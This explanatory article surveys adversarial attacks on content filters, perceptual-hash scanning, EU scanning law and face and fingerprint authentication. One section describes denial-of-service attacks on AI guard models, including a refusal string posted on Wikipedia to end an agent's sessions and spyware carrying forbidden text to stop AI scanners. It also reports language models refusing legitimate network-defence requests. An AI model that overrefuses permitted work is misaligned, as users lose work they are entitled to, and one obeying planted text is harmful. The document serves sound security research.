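Nudity warnings apply the same kind of model to private messages. In August 2021 Apple announced a detector that would warn users under 18 who were about to send or receive a naked picture, and would also inform the parents of children under 13.

No published study appears to have tested a parental-control product with adversarial pictures, video or text. Security research on these products has mostly been about privacy. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) reviews this work, including a study in which 34 per cent of the Android parental-control apps tested sent personal information without proper consent. Other researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in three popular apps. These findings show that some products are carelessly built, but not how well their filters recognise a disguised picture.

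The best available evidence comes from similar filters. The open-source nudity detector that Bethany and colleagues tested missed most of the altered pictures, even though the attackers did not use that detector's gradients. Results on commercial cloud services vary more. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) reports that 91 per cent of altered pornographic pictures got past Microsoft Azure's detector, while few got past those of Baidu and Alibaba. A parental control that relies on an openly available nudity detector is therefore probably vulnerable to a publisher who alters pictures to evade it. The degree of vulnerability depends on the product's model and threshold, and on whether it scores the original file or a screenshot, in which scaling may weaken the disguise.

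Control over the device may matter more than the model's accuracy. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes parental controls as effective if parents set them up correctly, because the controls can stop a child from installing software to get around them. But *Understanding Parents' Desires* notes that children regularly bypass such restrictions. Both can be true if many parents don't set up the controls correctly.

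Such extensive access to the device also creates risks. In 2009 China ordered that a filter called Green Dam be installed on all new personal computers. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but Abelson and colleagues write that it also searched for political and religious keywords and reported them to the authorities. Programming errors in Green Dam let any website a user visited take control of the computer.

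### Ad blockers

The closest example is a study of ad blockers. Like a parental control, an ad blocker examines a page that someone else has written and hides part of it. Older ad blockers recognise advertisements by their web addresses and the code of the page, which publishers keep changing. Newer designs analyse what the user would see, either by looking for a label such as "Sponsored" or by trying to recognise the advertisement itself in a picture of the page.

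In *AdVersarial* (2018), Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues attacked seven visual ad detectors. One used a perceptual hash, one read text, and one compared distinctive points such as corners. Two were neural networks that classified single pictures, and two were networks that located advertisements in a screenshot of the whole page. Barely noticeable changes misled all seven, with a success rate of 100 per cent. The researchers had built the two screenshot detectors themselves to imitate Sentinel, a project of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, so they did not test Sentinel itself. They also misled an eighth detector, which identified advertisements in radio streams.

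Screenshots make the attacker's task harder because an advertiser controls only part of the page and doesn't know what will appear around it. Tramèr and colleagues still found a single pattern that could be added to any combination of website and advertisement, with a success rate close to 100 per cent. The publisher of an adult site controls the whole page, so it would have an easier task against a parental control.

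Tramèr and colleagues say ad blockers face "essentially the worst threat model for visual classifiers". The attacker has plenty of time to prepare with a copy of the model, while the blocker has to classify images almost instantly as the page loads. Laboratory experiments usually limit how visible the attacker's changes can be, and that limit is realistic here because an advertiser has to show a particular advertisement and doesn't want readers to notice anything odd about it.

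The researchers also reversed the attack by making ordinary content look like an advertisement. Publishers might do this to detect ad blockers. Many websites already do so by including a fake advertisement and checking whether it disappears.

A more worrying version harms a bystander. In the researchers' example, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads an altered picture, which appears next to a harmless post by another user, Tom. The detector analyses the whole screenshot, and Jerry's picture causes it to mark Tom's post as an advertisement. The blocker then hides the post from all its users, and Tom may never find out. A parental control that analysed whole screenshots could have the same weakness.

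### How perceptual hashing works

Scanners for child sexual abuse material often compare pictures with a list of known ones. Child-protection organisations compile the list as perceptual hashes, so companies can use it without possessing the pictures. Companies normally compare the hashes on their servers, but they cannot do this with end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Client-side scanning is a proposed alternative in which the phone computes the hash before it encrypts the picture.

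One of the simplest perceptual hashes, aHash, shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey cells. It records a 1 for each cell brighter than the average and a 0 for every other cell, which gives a 64-bit code. If someone brightens the whole picture slightly, the average rises with the cells and the code usually stays the same. But a cell close to the average can switch from 0 to 1 after a tiny change, and an attacker can look for changes that switch many cells at once.

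The scanner reports a match when two codes differ in at most T bits. A larger T catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures.

Other systems calculate their codes differently. The widely used pHash and Facebook's PDQ first break the picture down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark, and keep only the coarse ones. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn the picture into 128 numbers, which it reduces to 96 bits. According to Abelson and colleagues, two pictures match under NeuralHash only if all 96 bits are the same.

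### Getting altered pictures past a hash list

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested five hashes on photographs of everyday subjects. They assumed that the attacker could obtain the hash of any picture but didn't know how the algorithm worked, which is a modest assumption for a scanner that computes hashes on the user's phone. In each of ten runs, they put 100,000 pictures on a list and tried to alter 1,000 of them until the new hash differed from the original by more than a set threshold. Across the five hashes, each tested at three thresholds, the attack failed on only one picture, with one of the hashes.

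Raising T didn't stop the attack, though it made larger changes necessary. Even at the highest thresholds, changes that the researchers considered imperceptible were enough for between 73 and 100 per cent of the pictures, depending on the hash. Meanwhile, false matches rose sharply. The researchers used 500,000 unlisted pictures to estimate how many images a scanner would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion pictures a day in 2017:

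| Hash | Lowest threshold tested | Highest threshold tested |
|---|---|---|
| pHash | 2 million | 3.3 billion |
| pHash without rounding to bits | 18 million | 660 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 1.1 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 796 million |
| PDQ | 1 million | 1.6 billion |

Jain and colleagues conclude that thresholds high enough to make the attack harder would probably wrongly flag more than a billion pictures a day. In their table, this is true of three of the five hashes. Operators would normally use a threshold close to the lowest one, which would wrongly flag fewer pictures but still many. Longer lists also produce more false matches, and some real lists contain millions of hashes.

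The success rate of over 99.9 per cent counts every altered picture whose hash was far enough from that of the original, including any that would still match another picture on the list. With 500,000 listed pictures and the highest thresholds, only 3.4 per cent of altered pictures escaped pHash completely, and 23.4 per cent escaped PDQ. These settings would be of little use to an operator, because the scanner would also flag a large share of innocent pictures.

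Adding altered copies to the list wouldn't help much either. When the researchers altered the same picture 50 times from different starting points, the hashes typically differed from each other by about the matching threshold, so a new altered copy would often fail to match those already on the list.

For a simplified hash of the pHash type, Jain and colleagues could also prove how large a change has to be. The hash multiplies the picture x by a matrix A that picks out the coarse patterns, so a change δ moves the hash by Aδ. The rows of A have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which means that

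‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖.

Moving the hash by a distance T requires changing the picture by at least T. This guarantee is weak because the change can be spread over many pixels. With a threshold of 1.6 and a reduced picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the minimum change, spread evenly, is 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. Attacks on the simplified hash that did not use its formula made changes of at most twice the minimum in 96 per cent of cases.

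Filters that use a neural network to compute hashes can be evaded too. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with full knowledge of the network. They changed the hash of each of 10,000 pictures, mostly without visible damage. Some ordinary photo edits also changed many of the hash's bits, although moderate compression had little effect. They expect such attacks to remain possible because the model will always be available on the user's device.

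Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Atkscopes*, used a single method against four systems: pHash, PDQ, NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA, so they used a leaked program presumed to be a working version. Their method can change anything from single pixels to the whole picture, depending on the features each hash uses. It got all 50 test pictures past each of the four systems. The small sample makes this result less precise than that of Jain and colleagues, but it extends the finding to two systems that Jain and colleagues had not tested.

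### The case for scanning on the device

Supporters argue that client-side scanning can detect serious crimes without removing end-to-end encryption. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that compiles hashes of abuse pictures, says that matching known images works, protects privacy and is already in use. Although altered pictures can evade hash matching, a scanner could still catch people who share unaltered ones.

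In August 2021, Apple announced a scanner that would compare photographs users backed up to iCloud with a list of hashes, but it later dropped the plan. A hash would have gone on the list only if organisations in two different jurisdictions had supplied it. Apple would have learned of matches only after an account had about 30 of them. Its servers would then have checked the pictures with a second hash, and a person would have looked at low-resolution copies before Apple reported anyone.

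These safeguards work well against accidental false matches. At a rate of 0.02 per cent, close to the lowest that Jain and colleagues measured, a person with 1,000 photographs would have 0.2 false matches on average. Reaching 30 by chance would be practically impossible if the errors were independent. To incriminate someone, an attacker would have to get at least 30 altered pictures into the victim's photo library, and those pictures would also have to match under the second hash. Apple could keep that hash on its servers, where attackers could not study it. Abelson and colleagues reply that changes that work against one hash often work against others.

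The safeguards do much less against evasion. Jain and colleagues compared an offender whose 1,000 pictures included 100 altered illegal ones with an innocent user who had the same number of pictures. In their simple model, the two were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. Requiring 30 matches may even help an offender, because a few disguises can fail without reaching that threshold.

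Abelson and colleagues raise broader objections that better hashes would not resolve. Users cannot inspect a secret list, so a government could add political pictures to it. The researchers also regard scanning everyone's device as mass interception, even if the messages are encrypted afterwards.

### Device scanning in European law

European Union law does not currently require companies to scan encrypted messages on users' devices. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, a temporary measure adopted in July 2026, lets providers scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The regulation expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, so it gives companies no legal basis for scanning them on the device.

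In 2022, the European Commission proposed that permanent rules also cover encrypted content, but by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude it. A longer Chinese version of the same article, *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), concludes that scanning on the device would probably be excluded too.

The remaining dispute was mainly over scanning unencrypted messages. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reported that the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament disagreed over whether services could voluntarily scan all users or would have to scan those under suspicion. At least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover new abuse pictures and the grooming of children as well as known pictures. Spain's representative mentioned more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish organisations had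 found on TikTok. Opponents included nearly 600 scientists. Breyer (2026) publicised their open letter on 1 December in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. Lekander (2026), in *EU's Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning collapse*, reports that the talks then ended without agreement, which leaves the temporary regulation in force.

### Making harmless content look forbidden

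An attacker can also alter a harmless picture so that a filter blocks or reports it. If this happens often enough, it is an availability attack in the traditional sense.

For a filter that gives each picture a score, the reverse attack need not be harder than evasion. In the toy filter from the second section, changing each pixel by 0.03 lowered a banned picture's score from +2 to −1. The opposite changes would raise a harmless picture's score from −2 to +1, and the filter would block it.

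NeuralHash matches a picture only if all 96 bits of its hash agree with a listed hash, so an attacker can evade it by changing a single bit. Struppek and colleagues needed about 5 calculation steps on average to change a hash, but about 1,190 to force a match with a listed one. Forcing a match worked for 90.8 per cent of the pictures and left more visible traces than evasion did, such as patches of colour.

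Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared both attacks on all four systems. They forced matches for every test picture with three of the systems, and for 92 or 98 per cent with NeuralHash, depending on how they measured visible change. The average number of calculation rounds shows how the effort differed when they used the simpler measure:

| System | Rounds to evade a match | Rounds to force a match |
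|---|---|---|
| pHash | 122 | 239 |
| PDQ | 79 | 65 |
| PhotoDNA | 138 | 551 |
| NeuralHash | 19 | 762 |

PDQ is the exception, probably because of its threshold. Unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of its 256 bits, and the researchers counted two pictures as a match if they differed in fewer than 92. Forcing a match therefore required changing about 36 bits to agree with the target's, while evasion required changing at least 92.

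That threshold is unrealistically high. Jain and colleagues estimated that even at a slightly lower one, PDQ would wrongly flag more than a third of all pictures. In practice the threshold would have to be lower, so forcing a match would be harder than in the table and evading the filter would be easier. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues also forced matches with PhotoDNA at less than half the threshold used in the table. This took about half an hour per picture on an ordinary computer processor, while an earlier method had needed four hours on a graphics card.

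The two attacks also harm different people. Someone who evades a filter disguises their own material, and the harm falls on the people who see it or appear in it. The reverse attack works only if the altered picture reaches someone else, who may then lose a post or an account, or be suspected of a serious crime. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them abuse material and then reporting them, and that automatic reporting could make this easier on a large scale. Struppek and colleagues warn that a government could alter pictures popular with its opponents and use the matches to find out who has them.

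Human review can clear an innocent person, but too many false alarms may overwhelm the reviewers. A parental nudity warning may have no reviewer, so a false alarm could go straight to the parents.

### False alarms in AI safety filters

Many chatbot services use a separate guard model to check each request before the chatbot answers it. These models usually run on servers, but developers have published the internals of several, so attackers can study them as closely as they can study a filter on a phone.

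Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so that guard models blocked requests containing them. In their scenario, an attacker, perhaps a competitor of an AI service, posts altered photographs of pets or landscapes online. When someone downloads one and asks the service to edit it, the guard model rejects the request as violent or sexual.

The attacker can't know what the user will ask. Shi and colleagues therefore moved each picture's embedding towards those of many different unsafe pictures, so that the guard model would flag the picture whatever the user asked. In tests with simulated users, between 78 and 84 per cent of the attacks succeeded against four guard models. The attacker had full access to each model, so the tests don't show how well the pictures would work against a model the attacker can't inspect.

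In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters that made the guard model Llama Guard 3 reject more than 97 per cent of legitimate requests. The attacker has to insert the string into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a settings file or tricking the victim into using a prepared template. Anyone who can change files on the victim's computer could also disable the program, but the researchers argue that unexplained refusals are less conspicuous.

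Some legitimate users have requests refused even when nobody is attacking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition and found that language models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests. The rate was 30.5 per cent for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent for similar requests without them. An attacker may therefore need only such words to get a legitimate request refused. Extending a guard model to more kinds of input can make it refuse legitimate requests more often, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) warns that attackers can exploit the additional refusals to deny service.

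An attacker can also overload a guard model instead of causing a wrong verdict. *From Shield to Target* (2026) tested this on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Other agents sharing the system waited 113 to 146 seconds. Limiting how much text the guard model could generate did not solve the problem, because it reached the limit and let through malicious content that it would normally have blocked. In one test, an agent submitted a financial transaction without any safety check.

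Attackers have already used forced refusals outside the laboratory. Anthropic had published a test string that made its Claude models refuse to continue, so that programmers could check how their software handled refusals. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) reports that someone posted this string on a Wikipedia talk page. clawtom, apparently an AI agent, fetched the page regularly, and each visit ended its session. Anyone with a Wikipedia account could have posted the string. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, notes that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

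Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, describes spyware that begins with forbidden text in a comment, which the computer ignores when running the program. The text appears intended to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. Conventional detection methods still work, and if a scanner treated refusals as a warning sign, the text would help expose the spyware.

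## Laboratory experiments on face and fingerprint authentication

Many face and fingerprint readers check both whose face or finger it is and whether it belongs to a living person. An impostor may therefore have to change two scores, while someone uploading a picture past a content filter has to change only one. Most experiments attack only one of the two checks, so their success rates tend to overstate the chance of unlocking a phone or opening a gate.

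### Enrolment, matching and liveness

A user enrols by presenting a face or finger to the sensor, usually several times. The system computes a numerical description of the feature, called a template, and stores it. When someone later claims to be that user, the system computes the same kind of description from a new image and compares the two. (Readers that keep updating the template can also be poisoned, as described earlier.)

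For faces, the template is an embedding. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the usual steps in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*. Software finds the face in the picture, turns and scales it to put the eyes and mouth in standard positions, and passes it to a neural network that computes the embedding. Cole, Newman and Lin (2021) report in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services* that Google's recogniser FaceNet, published in 2015, represents each face with 128 numbers. Aligning the faces raised FaceNet's accuracy on a standard test from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent, which removed about two thirds of its errors.

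Operators choose the matching threshold by looking at the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts.

The liveness check looks for presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake or altered feature, such as a mask or a moulded fingerprint. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) divides fingerprint checks into hardware and software methods. Hardware methods add a device that measures a property of living tissue, such as sweat, blood pressure or odour. Software methods analyse the image captured by an ordinary sensor. They are cheaper and more common, but many are learned models, so an attacker can look for adversarial examples against them too.

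Raha and Chae (2025) built a small network, typical of software checks for faces, for *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*. It examines the background as well as the face, because the edge of the paper or screen is often visible when someone holds a photograph up to a camera. In tests on printed, displayed and wrapped-around faces, the average of its two error rates was 2.7 per cent. The test set covered only ten people and included no adversarial examples.

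Designers usually develop the liveness check and the matcher separately, as Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection*. Suppose a fake has a 30 per cent chance of passing the liveness check and a 60 per cent chance of matching. If the two outcomes are independent, it passes both 18 per cent of the time. But they may well be related, since a change that helps a fake pass the liveness check can also spoil the details the matcher needs.

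### A changed file or a changed face

An attacker who calculates a small change to every pixel of a photograph can submit that exact digital file only through an injection attack, which bypasses the sensor and feeds a false image into the system, for example by replacing the camera's video stream. Hardware liveness checks can't examine an injected image because it never passed through the sensor, but software checks can.

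Unless the attacker uses an injection attack, the change must still work after a camera captures it. Guo and colleagues list lighting, viewing angle and the limits of printing among the obstacles. A difference of a few brightness levels may be lost in the ink or the camera's noise, so physical attacks tend to use bold patterns confined to a small area, such as a patch or a pair of glasses. A high success rate on image files is therefore weak evidence that the same pictures would work if someone printed them and held them up to a camera.

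### Why impersonation is harder than dodging

Suppose a face recogniser uses embeddings of 512 numbers and accepts any cosine similarity of at least 0.4. A new photograph of the owner scores 0.7 against the owner's template, and a photograph of a stranger scores 0.1. A dodger has to lower the score from 0.7 to below 0.4, and an impostor has to raise it from 0.1 to at least 0.4. Both changes are about 0.3, so the two tasks may seem equally hard.

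Converting the scores into angles between embeddings makes the difference clear. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to 46 degrees, 0.4 to 66 degrees and 0.1 to 84 degrees. The dodger has to turn the embedding at least 21 degrees away from the template, while the impostor has to turn it at least 18 degrees towards the template. The impostor's turn is slightly smaller, but it has to be in one particular direction.

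Suppose the dodger and the impostor each turn their embeddings by 60 degrees in a random direction. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the template, so the turn roughly halves each score (cos 60° = 0.5). The dodger's score falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the dodge succeeds. The impostor's score falls from 0.1 to 0.05, which is further from the threshold.

Poor light or a scarf can stop a phone from recognising its owner, but will rarely make a stranger look like the owner. Someone trying to avoid recognition also needs no information about the stored template beyond their own face, whereas an impostor needs to know something about the template they are trying to match. Cole and colleagues note that glasses designed for impersonation require the attacker to know the victim's embedding.

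Unlocking someone else's phone or account requires impersonation. Dodging, or avoiding a match, is useful against a surveillance camera that compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Some attackers fall in between because they only need to match any one of many enrolled users rather than a specific person.

### Printed spectacle frames

The best-known physical attack on face recognition uses spectacle frames with a printed pattern. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them* (Sharif, 2019) describes the attack, which Sharif and his colleagues first published in 2016. They calculated a coloured pattern that was smooth enough to print and could mislead a recogniser despite changes in how the camera captured the wearer. The frames typically covered 6 per cent of the picture. Wearers avoided recognition or impersonated chosen people,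 including the actress Milla Jovovich and the television presenter Carson Daly.

The main experiments were white-box. The recognisers were also easier to fool than a phone, because they sorted faces into a fixed group of people, in one case only ten. An attacker could impersonate someone in the group by scoring higher for the target than for the others, whereas a phone requires a close match to one template. Sharif partly allowed for this by also counting how often the recogniser's confidence cleared a security threshold.

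He and his colleagues later trained a network to generate frames that looked more like real designs, and tested some of them in brighter light. In the physical impersonation tests, they tried targets until one worked and reported how many it took. The success rates therefore don't measure the chance of impersonating a person chosen in advance.

Other early work focused on the number of attempts an attack needed. In 2018, researchers mimicked a user of a then state-of-the-art face authentication system in fewer than 130 queries. They found the boundary between acceptance and rejection using explanation methods, which show which parts of an input most influence a model's answer.

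### Recent attacks through a camera

More recent physical attacks have mostly aimed at dodging. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch made of blurred spots. They needed about 10,000 similarity scores from one recogniser, ArcFace, but not its gradients. The patch also worked in physical tests and misled FaceNet, which they had not used to design it. An attacker can collect these scores from a private copy of a recogniser, so limiting queries to the target wouldn't prevent the attack.

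In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), the patch appears on a smartphone screen, which is bright and can change patterns immediately. The researchers report that it evaded recognition by commercial services and a real camera better than earlier attacks did, without any knowledge of the camera's software. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to transfer adversarial make-up from pictures to real faces. It also describes 3D-printed face coverings that can evade both recognition and liveness checks.

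In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tried to impersonate people with Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion. A pane of glass between the camera and the attacker reflects a picture of the target, so the camera records a mixture of the two faces. The method requires no calculation and no access to the face recognition system.

They tested it with pictures of 100 people on five openly available recognisers. The untargeted attack succeeded in 35 to 45 per cent of video frames, a rate based on the nearest match without any threshold. Impersonating the chosen target was much harder. At a threshold that accepts 1 per cent of ordinary impostors, the share of frames that matched the target was:

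| Recogniser | Frames matching the chosen target |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0% |
| MagFace | 0% |
| VGG-Face | 2.8% |
| AdaFace | 5.5% |
| buffalo_l | 7.3% |

ArcFace never matched the target at this threshold, but in 13.5 per cent of frames it matched a third person who was in neither picture. This fits the geometry above, since blending two faces moves the embedding away from the first without necessarily bringing it near the second. The threshold is also lenient. If 1 per cent of strangers get through without any trick, 2.8 per cent is a modest increase.

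The liveness results need more caution. Three detectors accepted between 80 and 96 per cent of the frames with a strong reflection. To make the experiment easier to reproduce, Fitzsimmons and Czajka showed the attackers' faces on a laptop screen instead of using living attackers. A liveness check should reject a face on a screen even without a reflection, but the detectors accepted 90 to 95 per cent of the frames that had none. Two of the three accepted fewer frames when the reflection was present. The experiment therefore shows that these detectors failed to detect a laptop screen, but not that a living person behind the glass would pass.

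### Reconstructing a face from match scores

The highest recent success rates for impersonation come from a purely digital experiment in *Breaking High Confidence* by Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026). They assumed an attacker who has no photograph of the victim but can submit pictures and see the match score for each.

Each score shows roughly how close the victim's template is to one known face. An enormous number of templates could produce any single score, but many scores together narrow them down, much as distances to several landmarks narrow down a position on a map. The attacker estimates the template's position in the embedding space of a surrogate recogniser, and a second network then generates a face with that embedding. This works across different systems because faces that are close together in one well-trained recogniser's embedding space are usually close together in another's.

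A hundred scores can't determine all 512 numbers in an embedding, but faces vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so measurements along those directions capture most of what matters. When Kim and colleagues removed the other sources of error in one test, an estimate limited to 100 directions cleared a strict threshold for more than 97 per cent of faces.

The researchers tested the full attack at a false match rate of 1 in a million, whereas most earlier studies had used 1 in 1,000. With 100 queries per victim, it succeeded against 33 to 89 per cent of the faces, depending on which of three unseen open recognisers they attacked. On Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, they used a threshold of 99 out of 100, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, and the attack succeeded for 93 to 97 per cent of faces in three collections of photographs. When they repeated an earlier attack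 with the same number of queries, it succeeded for less than 1 per cent at this threshold. Other methods had needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries.

A stricter threshold gives less protection than its false match rate of 1 in a million suggests. That rate measures how often strangers match the user by chance, and these faces didn't match by chance.

The attack needs numerical scores, but someone holding a locked phone learns only whether it opens. An operator can hide the scores from outsiders, although Kim and colleagues point out that developers and other insiders may still see them. The attacker must also submit the finished face as a file. The experiment included no camera or liveness check, so using the face against a bank's app would require an injection attack or a convincing physical copy. The success rate dropped to 0.13 per cent against one recogniser trained to work with tighter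 thresholds, so recognisers don't always have the similar embedding spaces that the attack depends on.

An attacker who doesn't care whose account they get into can use a MasterFace, a picture designed to match as many people as possible. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) examined attackers who could buy access to the same commercial recognition service their target used. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, MasterFaces impersonated 2 to 8 times as many users as ordinary faces did within 5 to 30 login attempts. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, they impersonated 1.75 to 9.5 times as many.

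These multiples apply to a very low success rate. If a system wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 attempts, ten attempts with ordinary strangers' faces open a given account about 0.1 per cent of the time. An eightfold increase raises this to 0.8 per cent, still a poor chance against one chosen victim. Across 100,000 accounts, though, it would mean about 800 successes instead of 100.

### Partial prints and master prints

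Fingerprint matchers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, each of which has a position and a direction. The software shifts and rotates one print to align it with the other as closely as possible, then counts the minutiae that coincide within a small tolerance. More coinciding points give a higher score.

The sensor on a phone is often smaller than a fingertip and captures only part of the print. To avoid rejecting an owner who touches it at a different angle, a phone can store several partial images of each finger and accept a touch that matches any of them. This makes the phone less secure, because a partial print has fewer minutiae and is therefore less distinctive, and because every touch gives an impostor several chances to match.

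Suppose a phone stores 12 partial images of each of two fingers, and each comparison produces a false match 1 time in 10,000. A stranger's touch triggers 24 comparisons, so it opens the phone about 0.24 per cent of the time. Five attempts with different fingers raise this to about 1.2 per cent, if the comparisons are independent, which is about 120 times the error rate of a single comparison.

MasterPrints exploit this weakness. They are partial prints that match unusually many people because they contain common arrangements of minutiae. Researchers introduced them in 2017, using real partial prints and versions improved by a step-by-step search. For DeepMasterPrints, introduced in 2018, researchers trained a neural network to generate realistic fingerprint images, then searched for the images that matched the most people. If each of these prints matched 1 comparison in 1,000 instead of 1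 in 10,000, trying five would open the phone in the example about 11 per cent of the time.

A perturbation budget doesn't apply to a master print, because there is no original it must resemble. To use the print, an attacker must either mould the image into a fake finger or inject it behind the sensor. *Continual Few-shot Adaptation for Synthetic Fingerprint Detection* (2026) describes injection as a growing concern, because people or simple filters could often recognise older synthetic prints, while newer generative models produce very realistic ones. The paper describes detecting synthetic fingerprints as an unexplored problem.

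### Perturbed prints and physical fakes

For an attacker who has copied the victim's own fingerprint, the liveness check is a bigger obstacle than the matcher. Software liveness detectors get much of their evidence from fine ridge detail. In *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) mention traces of sweat from a real finger and rough edges left by the material of a fake.

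This evidence is hard to find where the ridges are indistinct. Fei and colleagues set three existing detectors so that each accepted 1 per cent of fakes. The best of them rejected 23 per cent of genuine prints with clear ridges and 77 per cent of those with unclear ridges. An operator could hardly use such a setting, and a more lenient one would accept more fakes, even ones that nobody had optimised to evade detection.

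An attacker can also alter an image of a fake until the detector classifies it as live, but then has to make a new physical fake from the altered image to use it at a real sensor. *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers made physical fakes from adversarial fingerprint images. The fakes had a high success rate over several attempts and a fairly good one on the first attempt.

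Some of the effect therefore survived fabrication, but the survey gives no figure for how much was lost. The difference between one attempt and several suggests that the effect was unreliable, perhaps because a fake leaves a slightly different image each time it touches the sensor. A fake that worked 30 per cent of the time would still have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, so a limit on failed attempts matters a great deal.

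### Results from the liveness competitions

LivDet, a competition held regularly since 2009, compares fingerprint liveness detectors from universities and companies on the same prints. Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) report the latest results in *LivDet2025*. For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data, so entrants had to choose their own and couldn't fit their systems closely to the test. Three systems took part in the main contest for sensors that people touch:

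| System | Live prints judged fake | Fakes judged live | Fakes that the whole system accepted | Genuine matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 7.5% | 16.4% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| Dermalog | 1.0% | 96.2% | 50.7% | 18.8% |
| JIIOV | 1.3% | 27.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% |

The first system accepted almost no fakes, but it turned away nearly every legitimate user. The third system had the best balance, but it still accepted about one fake in six and rejected about one genuine attempt in five. The matcher caught some of the fakes that the liveness check missed, which is why the figures in the fourth column are lower than those in the third.

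The method of making a fake finger had a large effect on whether it passed as live. Some fakes came from a mould that a volunteer had pressed a finger into. Others came from a mould based on a photograph of the smudges a finger left on a phone screen, a method that needs much less cooperation from the victim. JIIOV's system classified 6 to 7 per cent of the first kind as live, and 46 to 49 per cent of the second.

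Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar sensors. In *LivDet2023* (2023), they judged an average of 14.9 per cent of fakes to be live on sensors that the entrants knew about, and 39.6 per cent on sensors that the organisers had not identified. The results of the two competitions show that an attacker can gain a lot from a new material or method without calculating anything. They don't show whether detectors have improved, because the competitions used different fakes and rules.

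The 2025 competition also included an adversarial test for the first time. The organisers trained a surrogate model on older fingerprint images and used it to calculate small changes to images of fake fingerprints. The results differed sharply between the three systems.

The attack raised the share of fakes that JIIOV's system judged live for four of the seven kinds, by between 13 and 47 percentage points. The largest rise was from 31 to 78 per cent. UNIFESP's system, however, accepted fewer altered fakes than unaltered ones for six of the seven kinds. Dermalog's system rejected many altered prints, up to 88 per cent in one group, because it couldn't extract any features from them. The two checks conflict here because changes meant to make a fake look alive can also make it unreadable.

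Orrù and colleagues attribute the differences to the systems' designs, and consider detectors based on widely used open models particularly vulnerable. Three systems are too few to establish this. The organisers also describe their attack as relatively naive and expect better ones to do more damage. But they altered only image files and did not test how many of the changes would survive on a moulded finger.

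### What certification tests measure

Most formal tests of liveness detection use the ISO/IEC 30107-3 standard. It defines three measures: the share of fakes that a detector classifies as live, the share of genuine presentations that it classifies as fake, and the share of impostors' fakes that get through the whole system, including the matcher. The competition results above use these measures.

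The standard does not set a pass mark. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes login without passwords, adds its own requirements for the products it certifies. Fitzsimmons and Czajka followed these requirements when they measured their attack.

Tests using these measures can include adversarial examples but do not have to, because a laboratory can calculate the same error rate for a plain photograph or an optimised patch. The meaning of a certificate therefore depends on which fakes the laboratory made. A detector that stopped every printed photograph and silicone finger in the test might still accept a pattern designed to mislead it.

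NIST's one-to-one face recognition evaluation reports how often a recogniser fails to match two pictures of the same person when the false match rate is, for example, 1 in a million. NIST measures false matches using ordinary pictures of different people, not attacks. A recogniser can therefore do very well in the evaluation and still be vulnerable to the attack by Kim and colleagues, which succeeded against at least a third of the faces at the same false match rate.

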